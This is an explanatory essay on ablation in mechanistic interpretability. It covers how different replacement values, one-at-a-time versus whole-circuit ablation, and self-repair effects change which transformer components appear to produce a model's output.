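# How faithfully ablation methods identify the components behind a neural network's output

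## Circuits, ablation and the meaning of faithfulness

Ablation means removing part of a trained neural network and observing the effect on its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, use it to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. For example, they might look for the parts that make a language model write "her" rather than "his" after "The princess lost". Even a small language model contains tens of millions of trained numbers, so an explanation of a behaviour is useful only if it picks out a small share of them.

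There are many ways to remove a component, and they identify different components as important. A method may miss components that take part in the computation or credit components that do not. It is still unclear which methods make which error, and how badly, largely because it is hard to define "take part".

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as adding its output to a *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer holds several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. Each head moves information from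 the stream at one token to the stream at another. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* works on each token position separately and passes the vector through a row of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP layers take their input from the stream through *weight matrices*, grids of numbers set during training, and return their results through other weight matrices. A final matrix turns the stream into a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

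Because each layer adds its contribution to a running sum, a researcher can subtract that contribution and run the rest of the network on what remains.

A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can remove separately, and researchers choose how finely to divide the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models at two levels. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into single neurons. A component can also be an edge, which connects one head or layer to a later one, or a piece of a weight matrix. One such piece is the *subcomponent*, a matrix made by multiplying one column vector by one row vector. The subcomponents of a weight matrix add up to the original matrix, exactly or approximately.

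A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Some of the 26 attention heads in the paper's circuit detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

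*Ablation* of a component removes its contribution, fully or partly. A *mask* says how much stays: it is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the contribution, so that 1 keeps it, 0 removes it and 0.5 leaves half. (Some methods put another value in the empty place, such as the component's average output, and the choice affects the results a good deal.)

### Removing one part, or keeping a few

Two quite different experiments go by the name of ablation.

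In one kind of ablation experiment, the researcher removes a single component, or a small group, from the whole model while everything else keeps running. If the output breaks, that is evidence that the component was *necessary* on those inputs, given all the others. If the output holds, that shows only that the model can manage without the component while everything else is in place. The component may still have contributed to the output before it was removed.

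A researcher can also keep a chosen set of components and remove all the rest together. If the output is preserved, the set is *sufficient* to produce it. This does not show that the intact model gets its answer only from this set, or that the removed components did nothing.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe that researchers tend to examine components one at a time when exploring, and to ablate many at once when confirming a circuit they already have in mind. They also warn that necessity and sufficiency are usually not complements, and that neither implies the other. Papers do not always make clear which one was tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.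 No two of the seven earlier works they compared had made the same six choices.

Recent results show that the two experiments can disagree in both directions. In one direction, removing a few components severely harms performance, but the circuit that can do the task alone is large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the edges that four language models use to distinguish living from non-living things. Removing the top 20 edges cut performance to below a tenth of its normal level in every model, yet the sets of edges that could do the task alone were often large and spread out. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that handle images and text, where the kept heads achieved nothing until the set included nearly every head in the model.

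*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for some prompts, in which a circuit works well on its own but removing it damages the prediction less than expected. With a budget of 20 neurons per prompt, 14 of 16 circuits alone reproduced at least 95 per cent of the model's performance. Removing the same neurons from the whole model cut the probability of the target word at least fivefold in 11 cases. In the other cases, more of the probability remained, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways supporting the same word.

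A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task, then repeated the measurement with other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers and found by one common method, removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more on average than removing another task's circuit. These components seem to be necessary for nearly everything the model does.

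The word "sufficient" is also used in another sense, which can mislead. A researcher can run the model on a corrupted prompt, insert one component's output from a normal run, and call that component sufficient if the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and one later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that output already includes the information from the head. The neuron is sufficient in this sense even though the head is still necessary.

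### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Judging whether an output "survives" ablation requires a measure. For the name task, Wang and colleagues used the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Two more general measures are common in this literature. *Cross-entropy* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over predictions. *KL divergence* here measures how far the ablated model's probability distribution over next tokens is from the intact model's, and it is zero only when the two match.

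An ablated model can give the correct token a higher probability than the intact model does. Cross-entropy then counts the ablation as an improvement, whereas KL divergence counts any departure from the intact model's output as an error. However, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note the complaint that KL divergence puts too much weight on words irrelevant to the task, and they report task accuracy alongside it.

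*Behavioural faithfulness* means that the circuit alone gives about the same output as the whole model. Circuit papers usually call it just "faithfulness". It requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) is the average score of the whole model M and F(C) is the score of the circuit C with everything else removed. For the 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the performance.

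Their own work showed why it is not enough. When they removed all the heads they had identified as copying the name to the output, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they named *backup* heads, copied the name instead. A simpler circuit without the backup heads, and without some heads that make the right answer less likely, was about as faithful as the full one.

A second criterion, *completeness*, requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. For any subset K of the circuit, removing K from both the circuit C and the whole model M should leave the two with similar scores, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. A circuit that lacks the backup heads fails this test, because removing the main heads greatly lowers the circuit's score but barely changes the model's. There are far too many subsets to check them all, but tests on random subsets,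 and on subsets made of a whole class of heads, suggested that the 26-head circuit was complete. However, a search that built up K step by step to maximize the gap found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. Other methods show the same pattern of passing random tests and failing targeted ones.

"Completeness" has since gained a competing definition. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model makes performance on the task collapse, partly because results from a small sample of subsets K can be unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also equates completeness with necessity. This definition is easier to test, but it sets a different requirement. Suppose a component needs input from two others (an AND gate). Removing either input stops it from working, so a circuit can meet the new definition while listing only one of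 the two. If either input is enough (an OR gate), a circuit can be perfectly faithful while listing only one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit are in general different sets, and that each may omit parts the model uses.

*Minimality* requires that a circuit contain no irrelevant components. In the formal version by Wang and colleagues, each component must make a noticeable difference to the circuit's score once some set of other components has been removed. All of their heads passed, though for some the difference was only about 1 per cent of the original score. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván pointed out that this test checks components one by one, so a group that could be removed together without loss may stay in the circuit because no member can be removed alone.

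### Mechanistic faithfulness

The criteria so far involve removing all the components outside the circuit or leaving them all in, so they don't test what happens when only some are removed. Niels and Iván make the related complaint that formal completeness tests the effect of removing parts from the circuit but not of adding parts to it.

*Mechanistic faithfulness* closes that gap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the requirement that any subset of components containing all the important ones should be enough to compute the output. The important components' masks stay at 1, each of the other masks can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output should stay about the same. Goodfire, the company where most of the work took place, writes in its *Paper Summary* that one can remove an unneeded piece "(or not!)" without hurting performance.

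This is much stricter than behavioural faithfulness. With 20 supposedly unimportant components, there are 1,048,576 ways to remove some and keep the others, before counting partial removals, and the usual experiment tries only one. *Naive masking* means removing everything outside the kept set together, in one fixed way, and taking an unchanged output as proof that none of it mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the stricter requirement allows explanations of single inputs to be combined into an explanation of the whole network. In one of their cases, six subcomponents appeared to account for a computation that involved many more.

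*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses "faithfulness" in a related but different sense. It applies the term to methods that replace part of a network with a simpler approximation, where the worry is that the replacement produces the same outputs in a different way, as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. The definition by Bushnaq and colleagues concerns which of its own parts the network can do without.

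### Two small examples

Two toy networks, each with a single number as its output, make the differences between methods easy to work out by hand.

The *cancelling pair* has components A and B, with masks a and b:

score = 2 + 3a − 3b

The rest of the network contributes 2 to the score, and the score is also 2 with both components intact (a = b = 1). Bushnaq and colleagues mention this sort of arrangement, in which two components push the output in opposite directions, as a reason for wanting the stricter definition.

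The *backup pair* has components C and D, with masks c and d:

score = 4 × max(c, d)

The score is 4 when the network is intact. This example simplifies the behaviour of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Real backups tend to compensate less fully, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they restored about 70 per cent of what was lost.

People can reasonably disagree about which of A, B, C and D have a role in producing the score, even though the formulas show exactly how it is computed. Niels and Iván say only that the rule that a complete circuit must contain every backup head is a design decision, with arguments on either side.

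## What takes the place of a removed component

Later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains, so a researcher who removes a head has to decide what to add in its place. If A(x) is the component's normal output on input x, m is its mask and s is the substitute, the contribution becomes

m × A(x) + (1 − m) × s

Multiplying by a mask and adding nothing, as in the two toy networks above, sets s = 0. Zero often isn't a neutral choice, even though it looks like one, and much of the disagreement between ablation studies comes from different choices of s.

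### Common substitutes

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the network returns this number unchanged as its score. The table compares five substitutes for the component's output. The error is the squared difference between the ablated and intact scores, averaged over prompts.

| Substitute | Value put in | What it leaves in | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
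| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the component | 26 |
| Mean | Average output over a set of reference prompts | Whatever is the same on all those prompts | 1 |
| Resampled | Output recorded on another prompt | The same, plus details of the other prompt | 2 |
| Noised | Normal output plus random noise | Part of the original information | Variance of the noise |
| Optimized | The constant that harms the output least | No information about the particular input | 1 |

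*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over reference prompts and the variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, 1 of the 26 points of error under zero ablation comes from removing the variation, and the other 25 come from removing the constant 5. Those 25 points count towards the component's importance if the question is how to rebuild the behaviour from nothing, but not if the question is how the network tells prompts apart. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely separated one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

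The mean depends on which reference prompts are averaged. For the name task, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences built like the test sentences but with three unrelated names. This average retains the information that a name should come next and removes only the information about which name. An average over ordinary web text would retain much less.

Resampling can use a random prompt from the same task or a matched prompt, which is an altered copy of the original, for example with different names but otherwise the same words. A matched prompt disturbs the model less, but any resampled value can preserve too much of the information that ablation is meant to remove. Causal scrubbing, a more demanding test, swaps in activations that a hypothesis predicts will leave the output unchanged. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to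 fit numerical data, and resampled all of its components at once. This should have ruined the predictions, but the model still produced the sine operator at a high rate. If a model can give the answer with every component ablated, the same ablation can't reveal which component produced it, so it is worth checking for this before any circuit search.

Researchers differ more in how they use noise than in how they use the other methods. Some add it to the vectors of the input words and record the resulting activations, while others add it to the component's output. Both versions preserve some of the original signal. A third version replaces the output with a random value from a normal distribution with the component's usual mean and spread, which keeps no information about the current prompt.

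### Substitutes that mislead later layers

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two ways a substitute can damage the output. *Deletion* removes the information that the component carried about the input, and only this damage measures what the component was contributing. *Spoofing* introduces false information. The substitute may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

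Replacing a component's output with its mean can also distort the score, by giving later layers a value the component never outputs. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of all prompts and +1 on the other half, and a later layer squares that number, so the score is always 1. The mean is 0, and substituting it changes the score to 0, although either of the component's real values would have left it at 1.

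Resampled values are real outputs, but combining them with activations from a different run can still produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Enough such swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

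The paper also measured three common interventions on trained models, and each moved the activations away from their natural distribution. None of the three was plain zero or mean ablation, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about those methods.

An unnatural state is harmless if the next weight matrix maps the change to zero, because nothing downstream then depends on it. However, Grant and colleagues also constructed cases in which altered activations produced the expected output through a pathway that natural inputs do not use. An experimenter would wrongly take that output as confirmation of the hypothesized mechanism.

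### Six choices, three circuits

The substitute is one of the six choices that Miller and colleagues list. In full, they are:

- how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads, neurons or learned features);
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges, or complete paths from input to output;
- which value to substitute;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on a corrupted prompt;
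- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They took three published circuits and varied the test while leaving the circuits alone.

The first was the 26-head circuit for the name task. Its score of 87 per cent came from mean-ablating whole heads at the token positions where the circuit did not include them. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the typical score rose to nearly 150 per cent, so the circuit put the right name ahead by a much wider margin than the whole model does. Resampled values gave lower scores than means did, clearly for whole heads and less certainly for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

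Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, perhaps because an average over a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names. Prompts with the two names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the other order. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then taken the ratio of circuit to model. Taking the ratio for each prompt first and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, because the ratio becomes very large when the intact model's logits for the two names are nearly equal.

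The second circuit, from a four-layer attention-only model, completes parameter names in Python docstrings. In the original test, which resampled whole heads, the circuit gave the right name on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. With edge ablation, the circuit scored much higher when the removed edges were replaced with means than with resampled values. Restricting the circuit to the token positions its discoverers had listed lowered the score sharply, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

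The third circuit, in the open language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resampled values, its accuracy was 0 per cent. This is little evidence about the circuit, because ablating the entire model in the same way also gives 0 per cent. Each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling inserts a wrong answer, which is an unusually pure case of spoofing. Ablating the entire model with means gives about 33 per cent, the rate of random guessing among three sports. The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model retrieves the fact and did not claim a complete circuit, so this result does not contradict their findings.

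### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a correct circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. For each position in a string of letters, the program outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One edge in the network carries only the position of each token. This information is the same for every string, so resampling the edge's value from another string leaves it intact, and the circuit does not need the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so under that method the circuit must include the edge.

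An earlier benchmark overlooked this difference. It tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but scored them against a circuit that was correct for zero ablation, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that is correct for resampling and had all three work on edges, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

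The same reasoning applies to the name task. Researchers should replace a component's output with zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with its mean over similar sentences if they only want to know how the model picks the right name.

This argument is convincing for the choice between zeros and means, which changes what is taken as given, but it explains less about the choice between means and resampled values. If both come from the same reference prompts, both keep what is constant across those prompts and discard the information specific to the current one, so the task is the same. Yet ablating the whole model in the athlete example yields 33 per cent with one and 0 per cent with the other. The substitute itself does the harm that causes this gap, so the gap shouldn't count for or against any circuit.

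### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose to reduce this harm as far as possible. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and answer with *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component's output with the constant

a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a prompt drawn from the task and M(X) is the intact model's output. M_A(X, a) is the output with component A fixed at the value a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. The component's importance is the expected loss at a\*. No formula gives a\* directly, so the method starts with a at the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

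By definition, a\* is the constant with the lowest expected loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so replacing a component with either cannot give it a lower importance than optimal ablation does. Resampling from an independently drawn prompt cannot either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses that each inserted value would cause as a constant, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any importance above that given by optimal ablation must come from spoofing, since a\* carries no more information about the current prompt than the other substitutes do.

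Li and Janson measured the importance of the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. If importance means the information a component supplies about the prompt, zero ablation therefore overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold. The methods also ranked components differently, and the ranking from matched resampling, which disturbs the model relatively little, had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation but only 0.590 with the one from zero ablation.

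Searching with optimal ablation also found smaller circuits with lower loss than searching with earlier substitutes. The loss was much lower than under matched resampling, even though a matched prompt may contain useful information about the original, which the constant used in optimal ablation cannot.

Despite these advantages, optimal ablation has a drawback for testing a circuit that someone has already proposed. It replaces everything outside the circuit with constants fitted to minimize the loss on the task. A large remaining loss is therefore strong evidence that the circuit lacks something, but a small loss is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because the constants themselves may improve the output, for example by making later layers more likely to predict a name. The method also assigns no importance to a component whose output never varies, however badly the network would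 fail without it.

### Whether ablating weights avoids the choice

Bushnaq and colleagues ablate pieces of weight matrices and write that working on parameters "avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space". This is true in one respect, because their method, VPD, needs no reference prompts, corrupted copies or recorded activations, so it cannot insert an answer from another prompt.

But masking a weight subcomponent still uses zero as the replacement value. If a subcomponent's column vector is u and its row vector is v, it turns the matrix's input vector x into a contribution of u(v·x). Because the matrix acts linearly, scaling the subcomponent's weights by a mask m also scales its contribution, giving m × u(v·x). This is the formula at the start of this section with s = 0. Fully masking a subcomponent therefore has the same effect as zero-ablating its contribution.

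There are reasons to think zero is less arbitrary here than for attention heads. VPD learns to split the matrices so that as many pieces as possible can be removed on any given input, whereas training a language model does nothing to make its heads removable. VPD also trains the pieces for mechanistic faithfulness, which covers partial removal. Finally, every masked model is a possible setting of the original network's weights, although this reason is limited because such a setting can still produce activations that never arose in the trained network.

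The difference between zero and another constant appears in one of the paper's case studies, which traces how a small language model closes an angle bracket. The intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the selected output subcomponents of the last attention layer lowered this only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one too essentially destroyed the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues call this subcomponent a "bias" and think it matters because it sets the typical size of activations, not because it does any sophisticated computation. It resembles the constant 5 in the first example. If its contribution is nearly constant, it would appear unimportant under mean or optimal ablation, even though it is indispensable under zero ablation. In an earlier layer, keeping a similar subcomponent did not preserve the prediction, so the other subcomponents there must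 have carried information the model needed.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, replaced three quarters or all of the weights in chosen matrices of the language model Gemma 3 1B with either zeros or averages of the matrix's weights. The average over a whole matrix is so close to zero that using it instead of zero hardly affected the KL divergence from the intact model. With column averages, the divergence typically differed from the zero-ablation result by a factor of about 1.5. So weight ablation also offers a choice of baselines. The experiment does not settle what happens to bias-like subcomponents, because it used average weights rather than average contributions. A direct test would replace each subcomponent's contribution with its mean over many prompts and see which subcomponents stop being important.

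### How much the substitute matters in newer work

When researchers remove a few components from an otherwise intact model, they often reach the same conclusion whichever substitute they use. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on the problems fell by 40.6 per cent when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 per cent when means did. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with means instead of zeros. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked as the most important part for recalling facts whether the substitute was zero, a mean or a value from another prompt, although the sizes of the effects changed.

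The choice of substitute seems to matter more when an experiment keeps a small circuit and replaces nearly everything else. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used resampling to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. It then measured how much the circuits' other edges added to the accuracy of a core that all the circuits shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 with resampling, 0.141 with means and 0.004 with zeros. In the smallest, the other edges added 0.122 with resampling but reduced accuracy by 0.115 with zeros. Edges that a search selects under one substitute may therefore be little use under another. The figures for means in the larger models need some caution, because the core alone had almost no accuracy there. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score, partly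 because changing the substitute can reverse the ranking of methods.

Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, it has even given smaller circuits than mean ablation. One reason is that zeroing the other components also removes any that were working against the circuit. In the cancelling pair, keeping A and zeroing B raises the score from 2 to 5. Large opposing contributions seem to be normal in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that across eighteen models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution towards it. In one GPT-2-style model, eight neurons and attention channels were enough to produce the predicted token when all the others at that position were set to zero. The loss of opposition may be part of why so few were enough. *Beyond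 Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that the scores of isolated sets of heads varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and offers a similar explanation. One comparison set did well when only its heads were kept, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

Choosing a better replacement value does not make up for removing the wrong components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether removing one head at a time would reveal the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Scores ran on a scale where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Replacing the removed head with zeros scored 0.603, with resampled values 0.691, with random values of the usual mean and spread 0.699, and with means 0.753. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for what happens when other heads are also missing, scored at least 0.941 with all four replacements.

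## Removing components one at a time, by experiment or by gradient estimate

The most direct way to measure a component's role is to remove it, leave everything else running and see how much the output changes. In the cancelling pair, where the score is 2 + 3a − 3b, removing A changes the score from 2 to −1 and removing B changes it to 5, so each removal has an effect. In the backup pair, where the score is 4 × max(c, d), removing either C or D alone leaves the score at 4. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

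GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this on the name task. Wang and colleagues found that it still did well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first. The layers may back each other up, but eleven small losses could also add up to a failure.

### Self-repair

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues altered each head's output only along the paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. Three heads stood out for raising the logit of the correct name. When made to attend to a name, each of them put that name among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The backup heads also copy names, but on this task they mostly do so only when the main heads are removed.

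The experiment distinguishes a component's *direct effect* from its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, also includes the responses of later components. When later components make up for part of the lost contribution, the difference between the two effects is called *self-repair*.

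In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also break whatever depends on it.

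Later layers partly compensated for the removal of an attention layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, a response that McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. The two responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

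The MLP response is not really a backup, because no other component takes over what the removed component did. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component reads that contribution and subtracts 0.7. Without the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That is the correct measure of how much lower the logit would be without the early component, but a poor measure of how much the component writes, which is 1.

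Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with single attention heads and ordinary text. Their main experiment resampled each head of the model Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and they checked other sizes and families of model as well. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

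If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head.

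Part of the repair comes from a step that most circuit studies ignore. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. This step is called LayerNorm (or RMSNorm, in a simpler version). Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive, for a head with nothing but this step after it,

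change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

For example, a correct token might have a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head raises S/S′ to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the second term, even though no other component changed its output.

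Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, and advise treating the figure as a rough guide. The amount of rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, among the tokens where it mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91 per cent with resampled values, 99 per cent with means and 100 per cent with zeros. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale at its normal value during the ablation.

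The rest of the repair is harder to locate. Much of it often comes from a few neurons that normally oppose the answer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one well-repaired head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. A researcher therefore can't deal with self-repair by ablating a fixed set of neurons along with the head.

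### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still repaired itself. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss.

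Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. The first head able to do a job would do it and leave a signal that it is done. If that head were missing, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. Some evidence from the name task supports this. The backup heads began copying names when they received the stream that the main heads normally read, and on more general text they sometimes copy names without any ablation. However, Rushing and Nanda have the impression that the loss of some basic heads, such as those that look at the previous token, is not repaired at all.

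Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in unablated models. They measured the angle between what each layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it.

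Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it entirely could turn the opposition into support, mostly in early layers, so that the next layer wrote some of what was missing. They warn that full removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this support may have a separate cause. They did not measure how much of the final prediction the support restores. The correction is also absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

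### How much self-repair matters for finding circuits

Rushing and Nanda suggest that underestimating a component's effect is less of a problem in a circuit search, which only has to decide whether to include each component. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a component with a very large effect will usually still pass the threshold even if ablation measures only 30 per cent of that effect.

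This works for partial repair of important components, but not when repair is complete, or when two components of middling importance are repaired to different degrees and only one passes. McGrath and colleagues add that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal, which is the worst pattern for a method that ranks components by the damage their removal does. The test of backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, described above, suggests that this problem occurs in practice, since removing one head at a time identified the backup heads only moderately well, whichever substitute was used.

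Removing components in pairs would expose a component and its backup, but it takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP layers, which makes about 528 million pairs of edges. A component with two backups would still go undetected.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers can use *denoising* to find backups with less computation. They run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore one component's normal output. The component counts as important if restoring it changes the model's output. *Noising* is the reverse procedure, single removal with a substitute recorded on the corrupted prompt.

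The toy networks show the difference if "corrupted" means that every mask is 0. The table adds an AND pair, a network that needs both of its components, and a trio, which needs any two of its three.

| Network | Intact | One removed | All removed | Only one restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair, 2 + 3a − 3b | 2 | −1 or 5 | 2 | 5 or −1 |
| Backup pair, 4 × max(c, d) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AND pair, 4 × e × f | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
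| Any two of three | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Noising detects a component if the second column differs from the first, and denoising detects it if the last column differs from the one before it. So noising finds the AND pair but misses the backup pair, while denoising finds the backup pair but misses the AND pair. Chen and colleagues prove this for AND and OR gates in general. They also define an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately, and show that both experiments find all of its inputs. The cancelling pair is an ADDER gate with one negative input.

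Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so how much of an OR gate they recover depends on whether earlier removals stay in place. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm from 2023, works backwards from the output and permanently removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. In the backup pair, it removes whichever of C and D it tests first and keeps the other, because the output then depends on it. A method that scores every edge with all the others intact finds neither C nor D.

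Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two experiments. Their version of ACDC adds the damage from removing an edge in the normal run to the change from restoring it in the corrupted run, and keeps the edge only if the total passes the threshold. They also run the two searches separately and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

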